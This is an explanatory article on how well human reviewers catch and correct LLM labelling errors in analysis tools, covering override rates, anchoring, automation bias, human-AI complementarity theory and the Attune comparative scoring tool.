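# Human override of LLM judgements in interactive analysis tools: whether users catch and correct model errors

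## What it means to overrule a language model's judgement

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in response to written instructions. Organisations use LLMs to read records, such as survey comments, student essays, patient notes and job applications, when there are too many for people to read. The model assigns each record a category or score, and an analyst works with the results in a table or chart. Many analysis tools let the analyst overrule the model by replacing its judgement of a record with her own. This replacement is called an override, and a person who can make one is called a reviewer.

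Public consultations, in which a government invites comments on a planned policy, are a typical use. The Scottish Government held one on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and received replies from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations (*Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*). Consult, a tool built by a UK government team, sorted the replies by theme, and six officials then divided the results between them and checked them. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the officials left the model's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. That figure alone doesn't show whether the model was right in all those cases or the officials accepted some of its errors.

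### One comment, from upload to override

Suppose a city council plans to redraw its bus routes and 2,000 residents send in comments. An analyst loads the comments into a tool and asks for each one's main theme and a severity score, from 1 to 5, for the harm the resident describes.

For each comment, the model receives the text, the instructions, and the criteria, which are the features it should use to sort or score. One criterion might read "score 5 if the resident loses access to work, school or medical care". Real tools often supply more. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a system that gives the model background on the consultation, runs several models over each response, and keeps a theme only if a majority of them assign it. The model usually does not see the other 1,999 comments. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar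 and colleagues, 2026) traces inconsistent scores to this isolation. In its example, from a simulated disaster, a model gave the top severity score of 4 both to a child with no pulse and to a child who had a pulse and made eye contact. Clinicians gave the second child a 2.

The analyst sees less than the model received, with only the comment, a theme, a number and, in some tools, a sentence of rationale on display. Consult shows the response on one side of the screen and a list of themes with tickboxes on the other. A rationale can help, but Chopra and colleagues warn that it can lead to too much trust when it does not reflect how the model reached its output.

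In one of the 2,000 comments, a resident writes, "The new shelters are lovely. Shame that since the 14 stopped running I've missed two dialysis sessions." The model files this under "shelters and stops", with a severity score of 2. The analyst changes the theme to "access to health care" and the score to 5.

### Four steps, and how each fails

For that override to be fully effective, the analyst has to notice the error, know the right answer and enter it. The tool then has to apply the correction to similar comments and later runs.

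Reviewers miss a wrong label when they read it first, skim the comment, find the word "shelters" and move on. They miss some obvious mistakes too. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against the company tables they came from. Even with the right number on the same screen, participants corrected slips such as two confused digits only 82% of the time.

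Knowing that a label is wrong is harder. When only someone who had grasped the definitions could spot the mistake, the rate in the same experiment was 31%. The bus analyst may also not have decided yet whether a missed dialysis session is a 4 or a 5, and her standards may shift as she reads (researchers call this criteria drift). A reviewer can also sense that a label is wrong but replace it with another wrong one. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a study in which models rather than people did the reviewing, counts such cases separately as miscorrections. People make them too. Some of the Scottish officials ticked "Other" because they had forgotten or overlooked a theme already on the list.

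Entering a correction takes effort, which discourages people from making one. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to type the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Those who had to type marked fewer figures as wrong and accepted more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. In a chat-based tool, reviewers also face the difficulty of putting the correction into words. When Chopra and colleagues watched 12 practitioners try this, one gave up on a change, saying "I don't know how to phrase this".

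An override may also need to apply to similar records. If 40 other residents mentioned a missed appointment after a compliment, correcting one comment leaves 40 mistakes in place. But a correction can also change records the user meant to leave alone. The tool in Chopra and colleagues' study rewrote the scoring instructions after every request and rescored all the records. One participant wanted a local change but got new scores everywhere, while another expected a broad change and found that it affected very few records. In the Scottish trial, officials saved their changes one response at a time, and one asked whether the tool could do better on the next run so that nobody would need to check everything. Applying an override more widely helps only if it is right, because a mistaken one can introduce errors in other records.

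Losses at each step compound, so a reviewer who notices 80% of the model's mistakes, knows the right answer for 70% of those, and enters 90% of the corrections she knows will fix about half of the mistakes.

### Counting hits and misses

Suppose that someone has settled the right theme for all 2,000 comments, so that each has a reference label, and that the model got 300 wrong. The analyst then reviews everything, with this result:

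| | Analyst accepts | Analyst changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's theme is right | 1,615 | 85 | 1,700 |
| Model's theme is wrong | 180 | 120 | 300 |

Her catch rate is the share of wrong judgements that she recognised as wrong (120 out of 300, or 40%). Her undercorrection rate is the share of wrong judgements that she accepted (180 out of 300, or 60%). Her overcorrection rate is the share of right judgements that she rejected (85 out of 1,700, or 5%). Beck and colleagues define undercorrection and overcorrection rates in the same way.

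An overcorrection rate of 5% matters here because it applies to the 1,700 themes the model got right, while the undercorrection rate of 60% applies only to the 300 it got wrong. The analyst fixed at most 120 errors and introduced 85. If all 120 changes were correct, her review of 2,000 comments reduced the number of wrong themes from 300 to 265. If 30 of those changes replaced one wrong theme with another, the number fell by only five, to 295.

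The catch rate also means little on its own, because a reviewer who changes every label catches every mistake. The tool's log would record only that she changed 205 of the 2,000 themes, and it would record the same count for a flawless reviewer checking a model that had made exactly 205 mistakes.

The table is too coarse for the severity scores because it treats a 4 that should be a 5 the same as a 1 that should be a 5. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates one-point errors, which it attributes to blurred boundaries between neighbouring scores, from errors of two or more points, which suggest that the model misunderstood what it was scoring. The dialysis comment, scored 2 instead of 5, belongs with the larger errors. One-point errors are usually milder, but if the council reads only the comments scored 5, it will miss a comment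 wrongly scored 4 just as it would miss one wrongly scored 1.

### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the pull of a first suggested answer on a person's own judgement. An analyst who would have scored the dialysis comment 5 on a blank form may see the model's 2, think it low, and settle on 3 or 4, even after reading the comment and thinking about it. The Department for Transport's evaluation suggests how large the effect could be. The tool's F1 score, which measures agreement from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and surplus themes, was 0.75 against researchers who worked without seeing its labels and 0.93 against researchers who started from its labels and changed those they disagreed with. The two figures come from different consultations, so anchoring may not explain the whole gap. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) made a cleaner comparison, of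 labelling the same texts with and without suggestions, and found that people adopted the model's labels strongly enough to shift the overall distribution.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes two kinds of mistake that follow from it. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong suggestion without checking it against other information. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when the analyst never opens the dialysis comment because a 2 did not seem worth opening. The paper cites earlier reviews, which found that undue trust grows as the output becomes harder to verify and as the system becomes more accurate, so better models may not make review easier. Some people instead distrust algorithms too much,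 which is known as algorithm aversion.

Wrong suggestions can greatly reduce accuracy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, which was fictitious. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The drop alone does not show whether the cause was automation bias or anchoring, because a wrong suggestion from a trusted colleague might have reduced accuracy by a similar amount.

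### Errors and disagreements

All of the rates above require a reference label, and some labels are more open to dispute than others. In the emissions task, experts had established the right value for each table under written rules, so a reviewer who accepts the 2019 figure for 2020 has clearly made an error. But two competent analysts could reasonably disagree about whether a comment about missed dialysis belongs under "access to health care" or "reliability of service".

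Makinson and colleagues scored Consult against officials' choices, but noted that there is "nothing saying the reviewer label is 'correct'". In an earlier trial of theirs, two reviewers assigned exactly the same themes to only 62% of responses. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports a larger trial at the Department for Work and Pensions, in which reviewers left the model's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, while pairs of reviewers matched each other on 65%. It concludes that Consult agreed with people better than people agreed with one another. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every reviewer started with the model's themes already ticked, so doing nothing counted as agreeing. The 73% therefore includes correct themes, merely defensible ones and some that nobody looked at closely. The 65% is more informative, because two people who started from the same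 ticks still chose different themes for about a third of responses.

Xu and colleagues try to separate the misses caused by the task from those caused by the model. They give the model's instructions to two more people and measure how often those people miss the reference label. If the model is one step off on 20% of records and the people on 10%, the method attributes 10/(10 + 20) of the model's misses, just under 7 percentage points, to the task and the rest to the model. This rule is more a convention than a measurement, because it attributes half of the model's misses to the model even when people miss equally often.

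*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that treating a human label as the truth measures agreement with that human, and shows how to correct for this if the reviewer's reliability is known. Suppose an analyst confirms 76% of the comments that the model filed under "access to health care", and separate tests show that she confirms 90% of correct labels and 20% of incorrect ones. The share *x* of the model's labels that are correct then satisfies 0.9*x* + 0.2(1 − *x*) = 0.76, so *x* is 80%. The correction assumes that, given a comment's true category, her errors don't depend on the model's label. That assumption fails if she has seen the label and is influenced by it.

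### What each kind of evidence can measure

Experiments with planted errors measure most directly how often reviewers catch errors, because the researchers know where the mistakes are. But the mistakes are artificial, and the reviewers are often paid crowdworkers with no stake in the data. Other experiments compare people who review a model's labels with people who judge without seeing them. The difference between the two groups can show how much the labels influence reviewers, even when there is no settled answer.

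Studies of new tools tend to be small (Chopra and colleagues tested theirs with eight domain experts). They show how people express a correction and how the software responds, but they are poor for estimating rates. Logs of real use are larger and better for estimating rates, but they show less about that interaction. The Department for Work and Pensions trial covered 87,738 responses and 125 reviewers, and its records show what people changed and how quickly, but not how many mistakes they missed. Interviews can provide reasons for overrides that logs don't explain, but people can't report mistakes they didn't notice.

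Theorists use assumed error rates to derive the conditions for complementarity, where a person and a model together do better than either alone. Experiments are needed to find out whether real reviewers meet those conditions. Statisticians who study sampling calculate how many records someone must check to estimate how many mistakes remain, and the number depends on how reliable the checker is.

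## When human review can improve on the model: the theory

Suppose a language model labels 1,000 records and gets 900 right. A reviewer then checks them all and corrects 40 of the 100 wrong labels, but changes 2% of the right labels (18 records) to wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92.2%. If she had changed 5% of the right labels (45 records), the review would have lowered accuracy to 89.5%.

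Review raises accuracy only if it fixes more labels than it spoils. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) use an identity in which the change in accuracy equals the number of fixed labels minus the number of spoiled ones, divided by the number of records. The identity also splits the gain into how often a reviewer overrides and how good her overrides are. In the first case, the reviewer fixed or spoiled 58 labels, or 5.8% of the records. Of these, 69% were fixed and 31% were spoiled, so the gain was 5.8% × (69% − 31%), or 2.2 percentage points.

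Ma and Zhang tested overrides by AI models and computer programs, not people, on 150 competition mathematics questions. They found that similar gains in accuracy can come with different numbers of right answers becoming wrong. When at least five of eight programs had to agree on a new answer before it replaced the original, accuracy rose by 2.15 points, although 0.67 right answers per 100 became wrong. When at least six had to agree, accuracy rose by 2.59 points and no right answers became wrong.

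### Why better models are harder to improve on

A reviewer breaks even when her overcorrection rate equals the share of errors she fixes multiplied by the ratio of wrong labels to right ones. That ratio shrinks as the model improves. The table shows what happens to a reviewer who always fixes 40% of the errors.

| Model's accuracy | Errors fixed per 1,000 records | Overcorrection rate at which she breaks even | Accuracy after review if she overcorrects 2% |
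|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 10% | 86.4% |
| 90% | 40 | 4.4% | 92.2% |
| 95% | 20 | 2.1% | 95.1% |
| 99% | 4 | 0.4% | 97.4% |

The same habits that raise a weak model's accuracy by more than six points lower an excellent model's by more than one. If 30 of the bus analyst's 120 changes to wrong themes were themselves wrong, she fixed 90 comments, and spoiling 5.3% of the 1,700 right ones would have cancelled out that gain. She spoiled 5%, so her review would have raised accuracy only slightly.

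Holding the 40% constant is probably generous to the reviewer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in high-stakes settings, points out that errors become rarer as a system becomes more accurate, and that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets.

A more accurate model may also weaken reviewers' motivation. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) gives the accuracy of reviewed work as 1 − *p*(1 − *q*), where *p* is the model's error rate and *q* is the chance that the reviewer detects and corrects an error, which depends on the reviewer's effort. Raising *q* from 0 to 40% adds four percentage points to accuracy when the model errs on 10% of records, but only 0.4 points when it errs on 1%. An employer who pays only for accuracy would therefore have to pay ten times as much per point to make the same effort worthwhile. Extending a result by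 Bastani and Cachon, the paper proves that the required payment grows without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero. The formula assumes that reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one, so it overstates the accuracy of reviewed work when they do.

Even when review improves accuracy, it may cost more than it is worth. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows that review is worthwhile if it lowers the error rate by more than the cost of one check divided by the cost of one error. The reviewer in the opening example lowered the error rate from 10% to 7.8%, so her work was worth the cost only if an error cost more than about 45 times as much as a check. That might be true of missing a report of lost dialysis, but probably not of misfiling a compliment about bus shelters.

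### The most that review could add

How much a reviewer could contribute depends on whether she and the model make different mistakes. Suppose she had labelled the same 1,000 records without seeing the model's answers, with this result:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 760 | 60 |
| Person wrong | 140 | 40 |

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines three quantities that can be calculated from such a table. The opportunity is the share of records on which the person is right and the model wrong, here 6%. The risk is the share on which the person is wrong and the model right, here 14%. The ceiling is the accuracy of an imaginary judge who picks the right answer whenever the person or the model has it, here 96% (760 + 60 + 140 = 960 of 1,000 records).

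The ceiling is the accuracy of the better of the two plus the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. Here it is 96%, because the model alone gets 90% and the person could add 6%, or equivalently, the person alone gets 82% and the model could add 14%. So a reviewer who is much less accurate than the model can still help, but only if she is right on some of the cases the model gets wrong. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves a stricter limit for teams that combine answers according to each member's confidence. Once the correlation between the members' errors reaches a certain threshold, no such rule can beat the better member. The proof does not cover discussions in which people and models arrive at new answers.

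To reach the ceiling, the reviewer would have to know when her answer is right and when the AI's is. She is right on only 30% of the 200 records where exactly one of them is right, so accuracy would fall to 82% if she always insisted on her own answer. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that if the AI is the more accurate of the two, and the final answer differs from the AI's only where the person disagreed with it, the team beats both members exactly when its overrides are right more often than wrong. The reviewer in the opening example passes this test if she stood by her own answer on 58 of the 200 records and was right on 40 of those 58.

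Her results also show why overall accuracy can mislead. Seeing the model's labels raised her accuracy from 82% to 92.2% overall, but lowered it from 60% to 40% on the records the model got wrong. For this reason, Shi and colleagues measure accuracy separately on the model's right and wrong answers. In their experiment, people who had AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors.

Campagner and colleagues applied their test to seven clinical studies in which doctors recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI's, and then gave a final answer. In only three of the studies did the final answers do better than both the doctors' first diagnoses and the AI's. In a study of knee scans, radiologists kept their own diagnosis over the AI's 440 times and were right 202 times. Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 80% for the AI alone. In a study of bowel lesions, doctors who overruled the AI were right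 954 times and wrong 251 times. Their final accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% for their first diagnoses and 73% for the AI alone.

The paper's counts suggest that in the four failures, doctors lost more accuracy by rejecting the AI when it was right than by deferring to it when it was wrong. In all four studies, doctors whose first diagnosis was right kept it against a wrong AI at least 84% of the time, compared with 64% in the successful bowel study. But doctors whose first diagnosis was wrong also kept it when the AI was right, in 59% to 84% of cases. The paper instead attributes the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Reviewers of a model's labels may behave differently, because these doctors had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's.

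### Evidence that counts twice

A person and a model that rely on the same clues will tend to make the same mistakes, as when both respond to the word "shelters" and miss the dialysis appointments. The person may also take the model's agreement as confirmation, even though it is based only on clues she has already noticed. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) works out when this makes an AI's advice harmful.

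In their theory, a worker chooses between two equally likely answers. She holds some clues and the AI holds others. Each one's capability is the number of clues held multiplied by how informative a clue is. Someone with capability *c* who works alone is right with probability Φ(√(*c*/2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A capability of 0 gives 50%, the same as guessing, and a capability of 1 gives 76.0%.

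Three further quantities determine how well the worker does with the AI's help. Overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's clues that she already has. Awareness is how much of that overlap she allows for, from none (0) to all (1). Trust multiplies the weight she gives the AI's evidence, so a value below 1 means she discounts it.

The worker adds up the evidence, giving weight *u* to her own and *v* to the AI's, and picks the answer that the total favours. If her capability is *h* and the AI's is *a*, she is right with probability Φ(*r*), where

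*r* = (*uh* + *va*) / √(2(*u*²*h* + *v*²*a* + 2*uvaλ*))

The numerator measures the signal in her total, and the denominator the noise. The last term under the root is the penalty for overlap, because a misleading clue that both hold enters the total twice. A perfectly rational worker would reduce the penalty by setting *u* = (*h* − *aλ*)/(*h* − *aλ*²) and *v* = *h*(1 − λ)/(*h* − *aλ*²). A worker who ignores the overlap sets *u* to 1 and *v* to her level of trust.

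Suppose the worker has 40 clues and a capability of 1, while the AI has ten clues and a capability of 0.25. She already has nine of the AI's ten clues, so the overlap is 0.9. She trusts the AI fully and ignores the overlap, so both weights are 1. Then *r* = 1.25/√3.4, or about 0.678, and her accuracy is 75.1%, down from 76.0% without help. She gains one new clue but counts nine old ones twice. Ideal weights would raise her accuracy only to 76.1%. If all ten of the AI's clues were new to her, weights of 1 would raise it to 78.5%.

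A more capable AI does not remove the problem. At this overlap, and with the same full trust, the AI starts to help only when its capability reaches 0.8, or 73.6% accuracy working alone. Above a capability of about 1.07, or 76.8% accuracy, the AI alone beats the pair. The pair is therefore the best choice only if the AI's accuracy is within a band about three points wide. At an overlap of 0.5, the pair is best for any AI with an accuracy up to 81.6%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives the same narrowing from a related theory.

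A worker who ignores overlap can partly protect herself by distrusting the AI. In the worked case, halving her trust would limit the loss to about 0.2 points. But the same distrust would make her underuse good evidence from a strong AI, so the right level of trust depends on the tool.

Kong and colleagues estimated these quantities from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, saw an answer from one of two AI models, and then answered again. Among the 315 workers in the analysis, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% after they saw the AI's answer, but they gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the rational weight (a trust of 0.285). Workers paired with GPT-4o, the stronger model, reached 85.1%, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. Workers paired with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b did about as well as that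 model alone.

The researchers then simulated a rule that chose between the worker's first answer and the AI's, using the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. For GPT-4o, the rule scored 2.6 points higher than the workers' final answers. For Llama, it scored 1.4 points lower, probably because the workers could read the AI's reasoning and judge whether it made sense.

ChatBench does not test the theory's prediction about harm, because the estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. Overlap could be much higher when a reviewer and a model read the same short comment. But a reviewer who knows that the number 14 bus was the only one to the hospital has a clue that the comment does not contain.

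### Less effort where the AI is confident

People can give an AI's advice too little weight and still make less effort because of it. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 people to each judge whether 30 statements were true or false. Each statement appeared with GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true. Participants could search the web and earned a bonus for each right answer.

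People got 73.5% right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by following the AI every time. The scores were close because people's own judgement helped in some cases and hurt in others. When the AI's estimate was 50%, following it was no better than tossing a coin, but people were right 62% of the time. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

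Yet people spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. They trusted it enough to look less carefully, but not enough to adopt its answer. The researchers attribute this underuse of the AI mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgement. Participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false. The researchers estimate that eliminating this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while eliminating distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. The reduced effort lowered the accuracy of people's own evidence by only an estimated 2.7 points on statements the AI thought were probably false, and hardly at all on the rest.

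In a second experiment, accuracy was 74.9% when the AI decided its high-confidence cases and people decided the rest with its estimates in view, compared with 72.3% when people decided every case with the estimates in view. Hiding the estimates on the cases left to people barely changed accuracy (74.7%), so the gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI rather than from combining their judgements.

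The researchers also predicted what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o and people responded to its estimates in the same way. With GPT-4o, having people make the decisions raised predicted accuracy from 73.3% to 74.1%. With the newer model, it would lower accuracy from 86.4% to 83.0%. An ideal division of labour would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but they would add less than half a point to accuracy. The researchers checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and found the reference label wrong or ambiguous in 12. The model is therefore probably more accurate than 86.4%, which would leave people even less to correct.

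### Low trust and missed errors together

A radiology experiment shows how advice can do harm even when people give it little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. The predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average, judged against the pooled opinion of five specialists. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. Unlike the fact-checkers, the radiologists took slightly longer with the AI's help.

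The researchers estimate that radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own reading a weight of 0.88, where a perfectly rational reader would give each a weight of 1. Underweighting the AI cannot by itself explain the harm, because adjusting a judgement too little in the right direction still improves it. But the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same image, and this can lead a reader to adjust in the wrong direction.

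Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts the chance at 60%. The AI says 30%. Because this is well above the usual 10%, she treats it as further support and, under the estimated weights, would raise her estimate to about 67%. But if the AI's 30% rests on the same shadow, it may add nothing, or it may be a reason to lower her estimate. Her low trust in the AI limits how far she raises her estimate, but she still raises it when she should not.

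A reviewer can also reject too many of a model's labels and still miss most of its errors. The reviewer who fixed 40 of the model's 100 errors but spoiled 45 right answers would have done better to accept every label, so in that sense she trusted the model too little. Yet she also left 60 errors in place. If she trusted the model more, she would spoil fewer right answers but probably fix fewer errors. Trusting it less would have the opposite effects. To improve on both counts, she has to get better at telling right labels from wrong ones. This is hardest when the model's answer looks confident and she checks less, or when a misleading word has led both her and the model to the same wrong label.

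These theories leave out several features of analysis tools. Kong and colleagues assume that the worker's own evidence is fixed before she weighs the AI's, but a reviewer who sees a label first may look only for words that support it. The fact-checkers did see the AI's estimate first, but it was a calibrated probability. Many tools show only a label, with no sign of which labels are doubtful. The theories also assume that each case has one right answer, which isn't true while an analyst is still deciding what a severity score of 4 means.

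They also count each override once, although some tools apply a correction to similar records. Suppose the analyst correctly moves one comment to "access to health care", and the tool makes the same change to ten others. If four of those had the same mistake and six were already right, her override fixes five comments and makes six wrong.

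## Correcting scores: the design and tests of Attune

Attune, the scoring tool that Chopra and colleagues built, is designed to spread a correction from one record to others. (It is unrelated to a dataset of the same name that Shi and colleagues used.) The user describes a task, such as rating injuries from 1 to 4, and Attune scores every record. She can then drag a record to a different score, edit a rule or type a request, and Attune recalculates all the scores to fit the change.

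### The trouble with rewriting prompts

In the researchers' first study, 12 practitioners used a simpler chat-based tool. Each spent 25 minutes trying to improve the scores for one of four sets of records: disaster patients, student essays, monitor stands or CVs. All 12 had used LLMs as evaluators before, so inexperience doesn't explain their difficulties.

That tool rewrote its instructions and rescored every record after each request, so correcting one score could change others. Scores also changed when the instructions stayed the same. One participant complained: "Same prompt, same everything, but now I have a different distribution, why?!" Another wanted to cap the score of any essay under 5,000 characters at 5. The tool could only add this rule to the model's instructions, and the model might not follow it.

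The patient and essay tasks came with reference labels, and some participants used them to go straight to the mismatches. Participants in the other two tasks had no labels and struggled to tell whether a change had helped. Most users of real analysis tools don't have labels either.

### From comparisons to scores

Attune first shows the model two records at a time. The model decides which should score higher, or that they tie, and lists its reasons. Comparing every pair of 500 records would take 124,750 requests, so Attune compares a random selection of pairs, chosen so that a chain of comparisons links every record to every other. Chopra and colleagues state that the selection is 25% of all pairs, or about 31,000 requests for 500 records, although their formula, *n*(*n* + 1)/4, gives about half of all pairs.

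An LLM judge can find differences when it compares two answers that it misses when it scores each one separately. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a model that scored answers one at a time gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of pairs. When it compared the two directly, it called only 3.9% of pairs ties, and its accuracy at picking the better answer rose from 60.5% to 80.6%.

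Next, a model merges the reasons from all the comparisons into a list of criteria. Each criterion, such as whether a patient is unresponsive, has a yes-or-no or whole-number value. The model then checks every record against every criterion.

The scores come from an integer program, which searches for the whole numbers that best meet a set of conditions. If A beat B, A should score at least one point more than B, and if they tied, they should score the same. The penalty is 1 for breaking a win and 2 for breaking a tie, because a tie implies both that A is no better than B and that B is no better than A. The program looks for the scores with the lowest total penalty.

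For a win by A over B, the condition is

*s*(A) − *s*(B) ≥ 1 − *Mv*

where *s* is a record's score, *M* is the number of points on the scale, and *v* is 0 if the scores respect the comparison and 1 if they break it. On a scale from 1 to 3, setting *v* to 0 forces A to score at least one point more than B. Setting it to 1 requires only that A is no more than two points below B, which is true of any two scores on that scale.

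The program has to be able to break comparisons because a model's verdicts can form a loop, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and no set of scores satisfies all three. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) found such loops when three small open models compared households in need of housing and patients in emergency departments. If models confused only records of nearly equal priority, the share of three-record groups that form loops should shrink as a dataset grows, but it stayed roughly constant.

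Finally, Attune looks for features that are common among records with a particular score and rare among the rest. It combines them into rules, such as "capillary refill over 2 and altered mental state", and a model describes each score group in plain language. Because the rules summarise scores that Attune has already assigned, if it has scored a group of patients wrongly, the rules will describe the wrong scores and may still sound reasonable.

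### One drag, two changes

Suppose the bus analyst has four comments to score for severity from 1 to 3. In A, a resident has lost a job because the bus no longer runs. In B, a child is late for school twice a week. C is the dialysis comment, and D, like C, opens with praise for the new shelters. The model judges A more severe than B, B more severe than C, and C as severe as D. The only scores that fit all three comparisons are 3 for A, 2 for B, and 1 for both C and D.

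The analyst drags C to 3. Nothing can score higher than 3, so the program has to violate B's win over C, for a penalty of 1. Leaving D at 1 would also violate the tie between C and D, adding a penalty of 2, so the program moves D up to 3 as well.

| | A | B | C | D | Cost of broken comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drag | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C fixed at 3, D left at 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
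| C fixed at 3, D moved to 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| The same, with B lower | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| The same, with A and B lower | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If D goes on to describe missed hospital appointments, one drag corrects both scores. If D only praises the shelters, the drag corrects C's score but makes D's wrong. If the analyst was mistaken and C deserved its 1, the drag can make both scores wrong. The program treats every score a user sets as correct, so a mistaken override affects other scores in the same way as a good one.

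The last three rows of the table are equally good solutions, and Chopra and colleagues give no rule for choosing among them. A could therefore fall to 2 even though the analyst never adjusted it.

More comparisons would limit how far a correction spreads. If the model had also judged that A and B each beat D, moving D to 3 would contradict those two comparisons as well. The total penalty would then be 3 whether D moved to 3 or stayed at 1, so the program could do either. The spread depends on which pairs Attune happened to compare and how readily the model calls a tie. When Chopra and colleagues gave four models the same pairs, the share of ties ranged from 5% to 23%.

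### Which corrections bind

A user can fix a record's score by dragging the record, or limit the score to a range with a typed request. Editing a rule fixes the score of every record that matches it. All three corrections are binding, so the program must satisfy them however many comparisons they contradict. If two binding corrections conflict, such as a record fixed at 3 and a rule that puts it at 1, the program cannot satisfy both.

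A model translates typed requests into corrections of these kinds and shows the user a plan to approve. In one of the paper's examples, a clinician asks that only unresponsive patients receive the top score. The plan sets every unresponsive patient's score to 4 and limits everyone else to scores from 1 to 3. The program applies the plan exactly, but a model decided which patients count as unresponsive. If the model misread a patient's notes, the plan puts that patient in the wrong group.

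A target distribution, such as a request for more high scores, influences the scores but does not fix them. Each record too many or too few in a score group adds 1 to the total penalty, so the program balances the target against the comparisons. Suppose that, before any drag, the analyst asks for one 1, one 2 and two 3s among her four comments. The solution with the lowest penalty gives the 3s to C and D, the 2 to A and the 1 to B, because it meets the target and breaks only B's win over C. This puts the two comments that the model judged mildest at the top. If the model had compared all six pairs and ranked them consistently, that solution would break four comparisons, so the program would keep the original scores and miss the target.

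Changes to the criteria affect scores less directly. Adding a criterion changes no scores until the user writes a rule or request that refers to it. Deleting a criterion removes every comparison whose reasons mentioned it, even if the model also gave other reasons.

A user can also annotate a record with the score she thinks is right, without changing anything. Attune then reports how often its scores match her annotations. This helps her see whether a later change has undone something she checked, but it can't expose her own mistakes. If she also drags an annotated record to the score she gave it, the two scores match automatically.

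### Accuracy on three datasets

Chopra and colleagues tested Attune on three sets of records with reference labels from experts. The first set contained 86 disaster patients from the benchmark in *TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024). Medical professionals had designed the benchmark's solutions. The other two sets were 500 student essays, scored from 1 to 6 for persuasiveness, and 500 products, scored from 0 to 2 for how well they matched a search for "upholstered bed".

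The researchers compared Attune with a scoring prompt. They tested each method with no feedback, with one correctly scored example for each point on the scale, with the true distribution of scores, and with a written rubric. A program called GEPA used the feedback to rewrite the prompt's instructions. The table shows the share of records each method scored exactly right.

| Feedback | Patients: prompt | Patients: Attune | Essays: prompt | Essays: Attune | Products: prompt | Products: Attune |
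|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Examples | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Distribution | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Rubric | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

With no feedback, the methods differ only in comparative scoring, which added 24 points on patients but only 6 on essays and 2 on products. The product result may not be stable, because *Interactive Steering of LLM judges with Attune* (Chopra, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier poster on the same system, put Attune behind the prompt on that task, by 0.32 to 0.39.

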